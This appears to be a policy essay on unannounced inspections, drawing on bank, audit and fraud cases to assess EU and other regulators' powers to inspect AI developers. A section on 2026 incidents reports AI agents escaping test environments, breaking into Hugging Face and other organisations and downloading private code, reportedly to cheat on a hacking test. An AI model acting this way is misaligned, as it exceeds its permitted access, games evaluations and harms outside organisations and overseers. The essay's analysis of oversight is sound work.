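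But the custody rule did not apply for most of the fraud, because Madoff had registered his firm as a broker and not as an investment adviser, as an investment lawyer pointed out to the SEC in *Comments on Release No. IA-2876* (2009). The firm registered as an adviser only in 2006, after the SEC had relaxed the rule. Since 2003, an adviser could skip the surprise examination if the bank or broker that held the assets sent statements directly to clients every quarter. The SEC had reasoned that clients would notice a theft sooner than an accountant who came once a year. That works only if the bank or broker is honest, and Madoff's firm held its clients' assets itself and sent them false statements.

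The usefulness of an examination would also have depended on who carried it out. Madoff's auditor, a tiny firm called Friehling & Horowitz, had avoided New York's peer review by claiming that it did not conduct audits, according to Coffee (2009). It also did not have to register with the national audit regulator, because of an exemption for privately held brokers. If Madoff had been free to choose the accountant for a surprise examination, he would presumably have chosen the same firm.

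Government officials did no better, despite having more power. After several detailed complaints, the SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's business without ever checking the trades with an independent third party, according to Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his firm's account number at the Depository Trust Company, the clearing house that keeps ownership records for most American securities. Those records would have shown almost no trading, Benefits Canada reported. Madoff later told the SEC's inspector general that he had expected the investigators to call the clearing house on Monday morning and was "astonished" when they did not, according to a passage reprinted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*.

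In the Madoff case, a phone call to the clearing house would have been more useful to regulators than an unannounced inspection, because Madoff could forge his firm's records but not the clearing house's. Regulators could similarly use a cloud provider's bills to detect a large training run that was missing from an AI developer's logs.

In December 2009 the SEC restored the surprise examination for many advisers. If an adviser or a related company holds the clients' assets, the accountant who conducts the examination must now be registered with the audit regulator and subject to its inspections. The SEC pointed to advisers who had stolen from clients even though an independent bank or broker held the assets. One took more than $6 million and falsified the clients' statements. The SEC expected surprise examinations to deter such thefts and uncover others earlier, but acknowledged that no rule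 would prevent all fraud. Kaswell argues in *Congress and the SEC Should Enhance the Regulation of Investment Advisers* that the new rule would not stop a determined imitator of Madoff, because an adviser can still use its own custodian. Madoff would have needed many more accomplices if he had used a separate custodian.

### Unannounced inspections of Italian banks

The study by Passalacqua and colleagues is closer to a real experiment on unannounced inspections than any study of cartels or drug factories. It looked at mutual banks, the small local lenders that the Bank of Italy continued to inspect without notice after 2014. The banks did not know whether the Bank of Italy had selected them or when its inspectors would come.

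The inspectors were mainly checking for concealed bad loans. A bank that has lent to a failing company can lend it a little more, so that the company keeps up its payments and the bank does not have to record a loss. Recording the loss would reduce the bank's capital, which the law requires it to keep above a minimum. Banks report their loans to the Bank of Italy every month, but the reports show how the bank has classified a loan, not whether the classification is honest.

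Each year the Bank of Italy first set aside the banks that had passed its standard tests. That left about 143 eligible banks, which a computer ranked by a secret formula. Inspectors visited about 77 of them, and limits on staff and logistics largely determined how far down the list they got. The formula gave more weight to matters such as geography and organisation than to the quality of the bank, so the 66 or so banks that the inspectors did not reach were a reasonable comparison group. Using data on inspections between 2010 and 2017, Passalacqua and colleagues calculated

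effect = change at inspected banks − change at eligible banks that were not inspected.

Loans that banks classified as bad grew by an estimated 3.6 percent or so more at inspected banks than at the others, as they would if they grew by 5 percent at inspected banks and 1.4 percent elsewhere. The money that banks set aside for losses rose by about 3.8 percent on the same comparison. Both changes came within the first quarter after the inspection, and the two groups had followed similar paths before it.

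Inspectors found these loans because they could read files that the monthly reports left out, including the borrower's application, the documents behind the bank's decision to lend, the details of the collateral and the emails between the bank and the borrower. An email in which a borrower asks for another month to pay can show that the bank knew a "performing" loan was in trouble. An AI developer's internal messages could reveal a similar gap between what it reports and what it knows.

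The inspections also changed how banks lent. Total lending fell by about 2.3 percent and took seven quarters to recover, with the whole reduction falling on weak borrowers. Inspected banks cut their credit to these companies by about 66 percent compared with the other eligible banks. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the study defined a weak borrower as one whose loan the bank had reclassified as bad within a quarter of the inspection, and banks would be expected to lend less to such companies. But the study also tested other definitions, and healthy companies gained. When a healthy company's banks were one standard deviation more exposed to inspections (a typical difference between companies), its credit grew by 11 percentage points more and its workforce by about 2 points more.

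After an inspection, board members were more likely to leave the bank, and banks hired more staff for their internal control departments. These changes might last longer than the correction of a few loans. That matters because banks inspected more than once in the period went an average of 1,360 days, or nearly four years, between inspections.

The study has some weaknesses. Three of its four authors worked at the Bank of Italy, whose inspections they were evaluating. The authors could not see the selection formula, and they knew the rankings of only the banks that inspectors visited. The Bank of Italy also picked about seven banks by hand for each year's plan, sometimes after a tip from a whistleblower. The authors ran many checks for bias, and their main results held up.

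More importantly for AI, the study compares unannounced inspections with no inspections, not with announced ones. Passalacqua and colleagues do cite work by Abbassi and others, which found that banks moved money into safer investments before a review with a known date and moved it back afterwards. Banks can sell risky bonds quickly, but they can't make an insolvent borrower solvent in time for an inspection. Surprise was probably more important for the emails and paperwork than for the loans, since staff could have tidied up a file but inspectors could still look at the borrower's accounts.

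### Forced losses at Portuguese banks

Portugal inspected its largest banks on a much bigger scale after the government asked for an international rescue in 2011. The rescue lenders, which included the International Monetary Fund and the European Commission, wanted to know how much the banks' loans were really worth. Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues (2022), in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, studied two of the resulting inspections. The first, in 2012, covered loans to construction, real estate and closely related businesses, and the second, in 2013, covered company loans in all sectors.

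Both involved the same eight banking groups, which held about 80 percent of the banking system's assets. The programme's timing and intrusiveness largely surprised the banks, although these were not surprise visits, since the banks hosted the inspectors for months. The inspectors read individual loan files, talked to loan officers and could also question borrowers. They picked most of the loans at random and added some large or suspicious ones.

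The inspectors concluded that the banks had to recognise another €861 million of likely losses in 2012 and €1.1 billion in 2013, a little over 2 percent of the loans they examined each time. They did not tell the banks to stop lending to anyone. Bonfim and colleagues wanted to know whether the banks would stop anyway, and in particular whether they would stop refinancing "zombie" firms, which they defined as firms that owed more than they owned. They estimated a model that can be simplified as

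new loan = β × (inspected bank × zombie firm × after the inspection) + controls.

Each term in the brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false. The controls remove anything that affected all of a bank's borrowers, or all of a firm's lenders, in the same quarter. β is then the change in the chance that an inspected bank gives a zombie firm a new loan, compared with its healthy borrowers and with other banks. If that chance fell from 18 to 14 percent a quarter and nothing else changed, β would be −4 percentage points.

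The actual estimate was −3.7 percentage points for the 2013 inspection, about a fifth of the average chance of 18 percent, and −4.4 points for construction and real estate in 2012. Within a year, zombie firms were also one to two points more likely to default on an inspected bank. The eight banks were the country's largest, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results. But the effect was slightly larger, at about five points, when the study compared inspected and uninspected banks of more similar size or capital.

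The 2012 inspection also offered a rare test of deterrence. Banks that feared further inspections should have become stricter with zombie firms everywhere, while banks reacting only to the losses they had just recognised should have changed only where inspectors had looked. Bonfim and colleagues found no significant change in lending to hotels and restaurants, which the inspection had not covered, and concluded that the recognised losses explained the effect. I put less weight on this result than they do, because the estimate is so imprecise that a fall of two percentage points would be well within its margin of error. Still, there is no sign of a large deterrent effect, and an AI regulator that inspected only how developers protect their weights should not expect their safety testing to improve as well.

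The two inspections took 58 central bank employees and 289 outside auditors a combined 153,000 hours, worth about €10 million by the study's estimate. The banks recognised almost €2 billion in additional losses, so the inspections cost about half a cent per euro of loss uncovered. An AI regulator would probably have more trouble finding qualified inspectors than paying for them. Portugal could hire hundreds of auditors who already knew how to read a loan file, but few people can interpret a frontier developer's training and test records, and many of them work for the developers.

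Officials may not always have to inspect in person. In *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik studied Brazil's central bank, which uses software to find inconsistencies in banks' data and then acts on them. Banks responded by correcting the credit risk they had reported and by lending less to weak companies, much as banks in Italy and Portugal did. But such software needs detailed, comparable data from every company, which banks have reported for decades and AI developers have not.

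### When examiners side with the bank

Officials who spend months inside a bank rely on its staff for documents and explanations, and sometimes for their next job. Capture, in which an inspector or agency gradually comes to serve those it inspects, is hard to observe because the people involved rarely record it. Carmen Segarra, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, did record it. The New York Fed, which supervises some of the largest American banks, hired her in October 2011 and assigned her to Goldman Sachs.

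Segarra concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to soften that conclusion. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months in the job. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014.

Some of the recordings concerned a deal in which Goldman temporarily took over shares in the Brazilian arm of the Spanish bank Santander, which helped Santander meet a capital requirement. The senior Fed official at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady" and wanted to question the bank about it. The officials asked their questions politely, and afterwards one of them worried that too much criticism would discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals in future. That worry was reasonable for someone who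 depended on the bank's cooperation, but an inspector who can find documents without the bank's help has less reason to share it.

The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 without deciding who was right about Goldman. Recordings from one team cannot show how common such deference was. But in 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its failures before the financial crisis, and he also found that examiners deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up.

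The statistical evidence is better for smaller banks. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks, on a schedule set in advance by law. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the ratings that each group gave to the same bank. Both groups apply the same rules and rate banks from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest). The schedule does not depend on the bank's condition, so a consistent difference in ratings must come from the examiners.

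Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners then reversed some of the downgrades. In states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners, more banks failed and fewer repaid their emergency government aid. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at banks. State examiners gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. An examiner who is lenient with a bank to protect local borrowers may sincerely think this is in the public interest.

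An agency that inspected AI developers could drift in the same way if its government wanted national companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. Ministers could also tell it what to do, and the US government's AI testing centre faces the same risk.

### Do examiners trade leniency for jobs?

Many people suspect examiners of going easy on banks that might hire them. Economists call this the quid pro quo explanation of the revolving door between regulators and industry. Another explanation, which Lucca, Seru and Trebbi call "regulatory schooling", is that banks hire examiners for what they know. Examiners who want to be worth more to banks would then have a reason to be strict, or to favour complicated rules that only they understand.

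The two explanations lead to different predictions. If examiners were trading leniency for jobs, more should leave for banks when enforcement is weak. If banks want their knowledge, more should leave when enforcement is strong, because banks then most need help with the rules. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tested this with a large collection of publicly available CVs. It found that more people both joined and left regulators when enforcement was intense, which fits the second explanation better. It also found that regulators lost more staff to the private sector in booms, and that highly educated staff were staying for shorter periods.

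The study used figures for whole states, which don't show what any particular examiner did for a future employer and could easily hide a few corrupt examiners. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann looked at individual decisions in another field and found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the law firms and companies that later hired them. I think banks mostly pay for expertise, but officials who make decisions about one possible employer can still be tempted to favor it.

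People who change jobs can also take information with them. In 2014 Goldman hired Rohit Bansal from the New York Fed. He then obtained confidential documents about a bank from a former colleague still at the New York Fed. Goldman dismissed him after discovering this, and later paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

### How KPMG got the list of inspections

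The most serious known leak of an inspection plan happened at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Each year it examines the working papers from some of a large firm's audits, about 50 in KPMG's case. The firm knows that inspectors will come, but it is not supposed to know which audits they have chosen until it is too late to improve the papers.

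KPMG had a strong reason to want the PCAOB's list of planned inspections. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in more than half of the KPMG audits they examined in 2014, a far worse record than that of its main competitors. In 2015 the firm hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of KPMG and who copied confidential files before leaving. His new superiors soon asked which audits the PCAOB would inspect that year, and one remarked that he would never be more valuable to the firm than at that moment.

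Sweet's information would have been out of date within a year, but Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB official, joined KPMG that summer and kept in touch with Jeffrey Wada, a former colleague who still worked at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG. In March 2016 Wada gave Holder a list of banks whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. In early 2017 he left her a voicemail saying he had the "grocery list" for that year, and he sent KPMG his CV at about the same time.

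At the time of the 2016 leak, KPMG had just finished auditing the banks on the list and could still freely change its working papers for several of them. Auditors have 45 days after they publish their report on a company to complete these papers. After that, they may not delete anything, and must date and explain anything they add. Senior partners ordered a second review of the audits still within the 45 days, gave the staff a false reason for it, and had them correct the papers before the deadline.

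A leak of this kind does more harm than hiding a few mistakes, because inspectors examine 50 audits to learn about the thousands they do not see. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 percent of a firm's audits are deficient. Inspectors should find about 20 deficient audits in a sample of 50. If the firm knows which audits make up half of the sample and repairs all the deficient ones among them, inspectors will find only about ten. They will conclude that 20 percent of the firm's audits are deficient, and investors will trust thousands of audits that nobody has improved.

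The scheme ended because, in February 2017, a KPMG partner who had been warned of a coming inspection reported the warning within the firm. The PCAOB had not noticed the leaks in almost two years. KPMG told the regulators, and in April it dismissed five partners, including the head of its US audit practice, and one other employee.

Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, got a year and a day in prison, Wada got nine months and Holder got eight. The other three pleaded guilty and avoided prison. In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, about half a percent of its yearly US revenue. The settlement also covered cheating by KPMG auditors on internal training exams, including some on ethics.

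The criminal cases turned out to have a weak legal basis. Prosecutors had used the fraud laws, arguing that the list was the PCAOB's property. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held, in an unrelated case about a health agency, that a government agency's confidential plans for new rules were not property under those laws. A law on inspecting AI developers should therefore make it a crime in itself to leak an inspection plan or use a leaked one.

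### Remedies and the expertise they cost

Most remedies for regulatory capture put some distance between inspectors and the companies they inspect, but inspectors learn much of what they know from being close to those companies.

Rotating inspectors is the most common safeguard against their becoming too familiar with a company. The main American bank regulators generally move the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years. The study of medical device factories by Ball and colleagues suggests that shorter postings would be better, because inspections became less reliable as the same inspector returned. But a new inspector first has to learn how the company works. If that takes six months at an AI developer, an inspector on a three-year posting spends a sixth of it learning, and one who moves every year spends half. Rotation may add less learning time than these figures suggest,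 since developers change their systems so often that an inspector who stayed would have to keep relearning them anyway.

Higher pay helps a regulator keep staff longer and makes outside job offers less tempting. Congress exempted the federal bank regulators from the ordinary civil service pay scale partly for this reason, yet they still lose staff in booms. The PCAOB also paid well by public standards, but that did not stop Wada. No government is likely to match what frontier developers pay their researchers, and trying to would mean hiring fewer people. With a €6 million salary budget, a regulator could employ 40 inspectors at €150,000 each or 15 at €400,000. I would hire closer to 15, because there are few developers to inspect and a weak inspector may find nothing.

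A cooling-off period bars officials from working for a company they have inspected for a set time after they leave the regulator. In the United States, senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they were recently responsible for. A year's wait would have made Sweet's copy of the inspection list worthless by the time he could join KPMG. It would not have stopped Wada from leaking while still at the PCAOB, but KPMG could not have hired him soon in return. But many good recruits join a regulator because they expect to move on to industry. If Lucca, Seru and Trebbi are right that companies mainly want regulators' knowledge, a long ban would drive away capable people to stop a few dishonest ones. A year's paid wait seems a reasonable compromise for AI inspectors, whose knowledge of a developer's unreleased models would be fairly old by then.

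Regulators can also send a second team that has no relationship with the company to protect. When the European Central Bank inspects a large bank on site, the inspection's leader comes from outside the team that supervises the bank day to day. The Bank of Italy mixes the two groups. A typical team at a mutual bank has three inspectors from Rome and two from the local office, and the leader cannot be local. The local inspectors know the borrowers, and the ones from Rome don't live near the bank's directors. The same arrangement would suit the permanent supervision that Wills and others propose for AI developers, because officials who sat in a developer's office every day would be the most exposed to capture. But adding a second team takes roughly twice as many experts, who would be hard to find.

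Keeping the plan secret needs fewer experts than any of these. The PCAOB's list was valuable because it existed for months and several people could read it. A regulator could decide which developer to visit only days ahead, tell the inspectors on the morning of the visit, and choose which test runs and messages to examine only after the inspectors arrived. That would leave very little to leak. But the inspectors would have no time to study the developer's systems beforehand, so the regulator would have to train them on every developer it might send them to.

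## Powers that regulators already hold over AI developers

By early December 2026, no safety regulator had publicly reported an unannounced inspection of a frontier developer, although several already had some legal power to conduct one. The EU's powers are the most detailed, and they depend on a distinction between AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, as ChatGPT is built on OpenAI's GPT models. EU officials can inspect a system without notice, but they must write to the developer before inspecting a model, and the EU's rules on catastrophic risk apply to models.

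### Models: access by a deadline

The EU's AI Act has set rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. All developers of these models must document them. Developers of models that may pose "systemic risk", in practice frontier models, must also address dangers such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

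Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request information from a developer. The Commission can ask for the documentation the developer has to keep, and for anything else it needs to check whether the developer is following the rules. It has to state the purpose of the request.

Article 92 lets officials test a model themselves. According to the European Commission's online text of the provision, *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult the board on which the member states sit. It can then evaluate a model if the developer's answers to an information request were not enough to check compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists, without first sending an information request. Before asking for access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests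 and safeguards. That would help officials ask for the right things, but the developer would learn what worries them.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lists source code, weights and hosting infrastructure among the things the European Commission can access. Officials may get every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and may inspect and change the system's state while using the model. The developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can specify a required connection speed.

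The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what officials do with the model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A developer that could read the officials' questions might adjust the model before they had finished, or train the next one to give the right answers. With logging off, it knows that a test is under way but not what it consists of. Auditors of American investment funds have a similar advantage when they announce a visit but don't disclose which transactions they will check. Without logs, however, the developer would have no record of its own to show whether officials were the source if a copy of the weights later leaked.

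Article 92 gives officials access to the model but not to employees' messages about it. It does not let them enter an office, question staff on the spot or copy a mailbox. To see messages, minutes and risk assessments, officials have to send an Article 91 request and rely on the developer to find the documents.

Access also follows a written decision with a time limit, so the developer always has some warning. The implementing regulation sets no minimum, so the Commission could in principle demand access within a day. But it has to consider the interests of everyone concerned when setting the limit, and it can grant an extension if the developer gives good reasons before the deadline. A developer could not retrain a frontier model in a day, so a short deadline may work nearly as well as surprise for testing a released model, though not for obtaining its test logs.

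For a large developer, the maximum fine for refusing access is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, the same as for breaking the safety rules. The developer therefore gains little by refusing unless it fears something worse than a fine, such as losing the right to sell the model. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, so a refusal alone would not be enough.

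### Systems: entry without notice

The power to inspect without notice comes from product safety law. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020 lets national authorities that check products such as toys and machinery make "unannounced on-site inspections" and enter any premises a company uses for its business. The AI Act extended these powers to cover AI systems. It also gave the AI Office the same powers, in general terms, over systems a developer builds on its own model.

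A 2026 amending law, known as the digital omnibus, spelled out those powers. It entered into force on 27 July, and the AI Office could use the new powers from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the office alone supervises most AI systems made by the same company or group as their underlying model, which should include the ChatGPT and Claude apps. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, such as the chatbot Grok on X. National authorities still supervise some areas, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts.

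The EU AI Act's *Article 75a*, added by the omnibus, lets officials enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data on any medium, ask staff for explanations, record the answers, and seal rooms and records. Officials must tell the national authority beforehand, but they don't have to tell the company what they are investigating, or why, until they conduct the inspection. If someone obstructs them, the national authority must help. National judges have the same limited power over these inspections as they do in competition cases.

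All this closely resembles a cartel raid, by design. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described the inspection powers in a draft by the member states as comparable to those in competition law. Unlike cartel investigators, the AI Office can inspect remotely and order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to check compliance. The Commission was still seeking both powers for its cartel cases in 2025. However, Article 75a does not cover private homes.

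Officials who enter under Article 75a have few rules to enforce. The duties to assess and reduce catastrophic risks apply to models, whereas the rules already in force for systems mainly ban certain uses of AI and require transparency. The detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, apply only from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028. In late 2026, officials could therefore enter a developer's Dublin office without notice to check whether its chatbot tells people that it is a machine, but not whether the model behind it failed a biological weapons test.

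Officials who enter a developer's premises to check a chatbot might be able to use test results for the underlying model if they come across them by chance. Article 75a allows the AI Office to use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, and those purposes include the rules on models. But under the *Deutsche Bahn* ruling, the Commission could not tell officials to look for such evidence. A developer would also argue that Parliament and the member states chose to leave entry out of the powers over models. Legislators could settle the matter with a short amendment extending Article 75a to general-purpose models.

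Two other EU laws already let the Commission inspect technology companies without notice. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act covers companies the Commission has named "gatekeepers", including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Under both laws, officials can enter offices, copy records and demand explanations of algorithms. The maximum fines for refusing an inspection are the same as for refusing a cartel raid. The laws deal with matters such as illegal content and fair competition, so officials could use them to examine a developer's safety tests only if the tests bore on such matters. In January 2026 the Commission used a milder power under the Digital Services Act to order X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year.

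The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also gives data protection authorities access to a company's premises and data-processing equipment, under procedures that each country sets. A company that denies them access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, which is more than the AI Act's maximum for refusing access to a model. Training data and chat logs contain a lot of personal information, so these authorities have good reason to look at much of what a developer stores, but they have no mandate to judge whether a model is dangerous.

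### The first test: agents that broke out

The first test case for the AI Office's powers over models arose before those powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that they did it to cheat on the test. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Reports of how many agents took part range from more than 700 to more than 1,000. In October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations whose systems its agents might have accessed.

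Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that models had broken into three outside organisations. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* explains that the models had been told they were in a closed simulation, but a setup error had given them access to the live internet. It adds that they got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner.

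Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves and had briefed the Commission by 31 July, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters, so officials learned of them without a surprise inspection. But officials could not confirm from a briefing whether the companies had found everything. Anthropic's count of three is based on its own search of its logs. According to a later Reuters report, OpenAI's agents had already been probing Hugging Face in May. An inspector who read the test logs in June might have noticed this, whether or not the visit was announced in advance.

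The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, but any answer it gives must be correct. The Act does, however, allow the Commission to fine model developers for ignoring a request under Article 91.

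MLex reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The requests did not go to every developer. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Press accounts say the AI Office sent the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Faisal gives the date as 14 October, but Virkkunen spoke about the requests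 in Dublin that day, so the letters may be older.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, officials were still working from what the two companies had chosen to send them, and anyone at either company who wanted to delete something would have had plenty of time to do so.

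The Commission may have been right to start with letters, since the companies were cooperating and under Article 92 an evaluation generally follows an information request. It could also have investigated the systemic risk directly and demanded access to the models in August. That would have shown what the models could do, but officials would have needed the test logs and the staff's messages to learn how the staff had set up the tests and which warnings they had missed.

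### Whether the Act covers the break-ins at all

All of these powers depend on whether the AI Act applies to what happened. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exclusion covers the two incidents, since both happened during tests. According to Faisal, Commission officials think the exclusion no longer protects the developer once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU.

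The wording supports arguments on both sides. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and agents that break into another company's servers are operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither developer intended its agents to leave the laboratory. The Commission's better argument may be that some of the models were already on the market. Faisal describes only one of the three Anthropic models as an unreleased test version. A developer has to keep assessing the risks of a model after releasing it, and an exemption for work before release does not obviously cover later tests of the same model.

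Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would also matter for models that a company uses only in-house. If the courts reject it, neither an information request nor a raid under the AI Act could cover much of what developers do before release, when outsiders know least about the most capable models. If legislators gave inspectors a right of entry without changing Article 2(8), inspectors might still lack access to the work that legislators most wanted them to examine.

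### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's powers took effect, according to Stan. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number of people working on AI safety at 40. That is about one person for each of the more than 30 companies they have to deal with. Portugal's inspections of eight banking groups took 347 people, but they had far more loan files to read than an AI inspector would have models to test.

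A unit of this size could still inspect the frontier developers if that were its main job. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one inspection took 12 people three months, including time to read what they had copied. Three teams could then finish 12 inspections a year, or two for each of six developers. But nobody would be left to write information requests, run evaluations or advise on new rules. The unit would also lose most of a year's work on other companies if a developer fought each inspection in court.

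The Commission can bring in outside experts to evaluate models, but its rules make the best-qualified ones hard to use. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contract with a developer in the previous 12 months. Many people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer in that time. The Commission would be unwise to drop the rule, because it protects against the kind of conflict that arose between KPMG and its inspectors. It could instead offer longer appointments that pay enough for experts to give up their other clients.

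The AI Office may find it easier to get money than staff. The omnibus requires that the office have adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure, and lets it recover the full cost of its work on systems from companies that break the rules. But the office can recover that money only after proving a breach, so the money cannot pay for inspections that find nothing.

### Other countries' powers

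Outside the EU, the laws and bills on frontier AI mostly rely on companies' own reports. Where officials can enter, the penalties for resisting them vary greatly.

| Law or agency | May officials enter? | Notice to the company | Cost of refusing or not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, if they suspect a breach | Seven days, or none if evidence is at risk | Up to 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order |
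| China's generative AI measures | They may inspect services; the measures do not mention premises | Not specified | A warning, then possible suspension of the service |
| California's SB 53 | No | Not applicable | Up to $1 million per violation for missing or false reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Not applicable | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act, a US bill | It relies on a licensed private verifier | Possibly none; the verifier has access "at any time" | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
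| US Federal Trade Commission | Not in practice | A deadline in a written demand | Nothing until a court orders the company to comply |

South Korea's regulators have the clearest right of entry. Under the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, science ministry officials can enter a company's offices and examine its records if they suspect it has broken certain duties, including the safety duties for models trained with the most computing power. A general law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice, but officials can hand over the notice on arrival if advance warning might lead the company to destroy evidence. This is a sensible rule that AI inspection laws elsewhere could copy.

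The Korean penalty is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised companies that it would not impose fines for at least a year. Such a fine would not deter a developer that could save €10 million by skipping safety tests, even if the developer were certain to be caught. Korean officials would have to rely on publicity, or on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the government.

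China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let the authorities inspect services that companies offer to the public. A company must explain the source, size and type of its training data, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work, and must give officials technical help. The measures do not mention notice or entry, but separate police rules from 2018 let officers enter the offices and machine rooms of internet companies to check their security. If a company refuses to correct a breach, the authorities can suspend its service, which is a far greater threat to a chatbot company than the Korean fine. The measures do not apply to models that a company has not offered to the public, including those it uses in-house. The EU's research exemption may also leave out in-house use.

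California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. They must also regularly send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from in-house use. This gives officials some knowledge of unreleased models, but the companies write the summaries. The state attorney general can sue over a false statement but would need records or a witness to prove it false, which is partly why the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

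New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator. That regulator's examiners regularly enter banks, but the act does not give the new office a right to enter AI developers' premises. Illinois goes further than either state by requiring annual audits, although the auditors come from outside the government.

Two proposals in the US Congress leave most of the checking to private evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would have the government license them. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which became public in October 2026. According to The Next Web, evaluators would need no licence under that draft, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would need strong evidence to meet that standard, and much of it would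 be in the developer's records.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers and competition, already has legal powers to obtain such records. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The news came a day after several of the companies' leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The FTC was drafting civil investigative demands, which are formal orders for documents, written answers or testimony. It also planned to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Like the clearing house's records in the Madoff case, an outside evaluator's records can be useful because the company under investigation cannot rewrite them.

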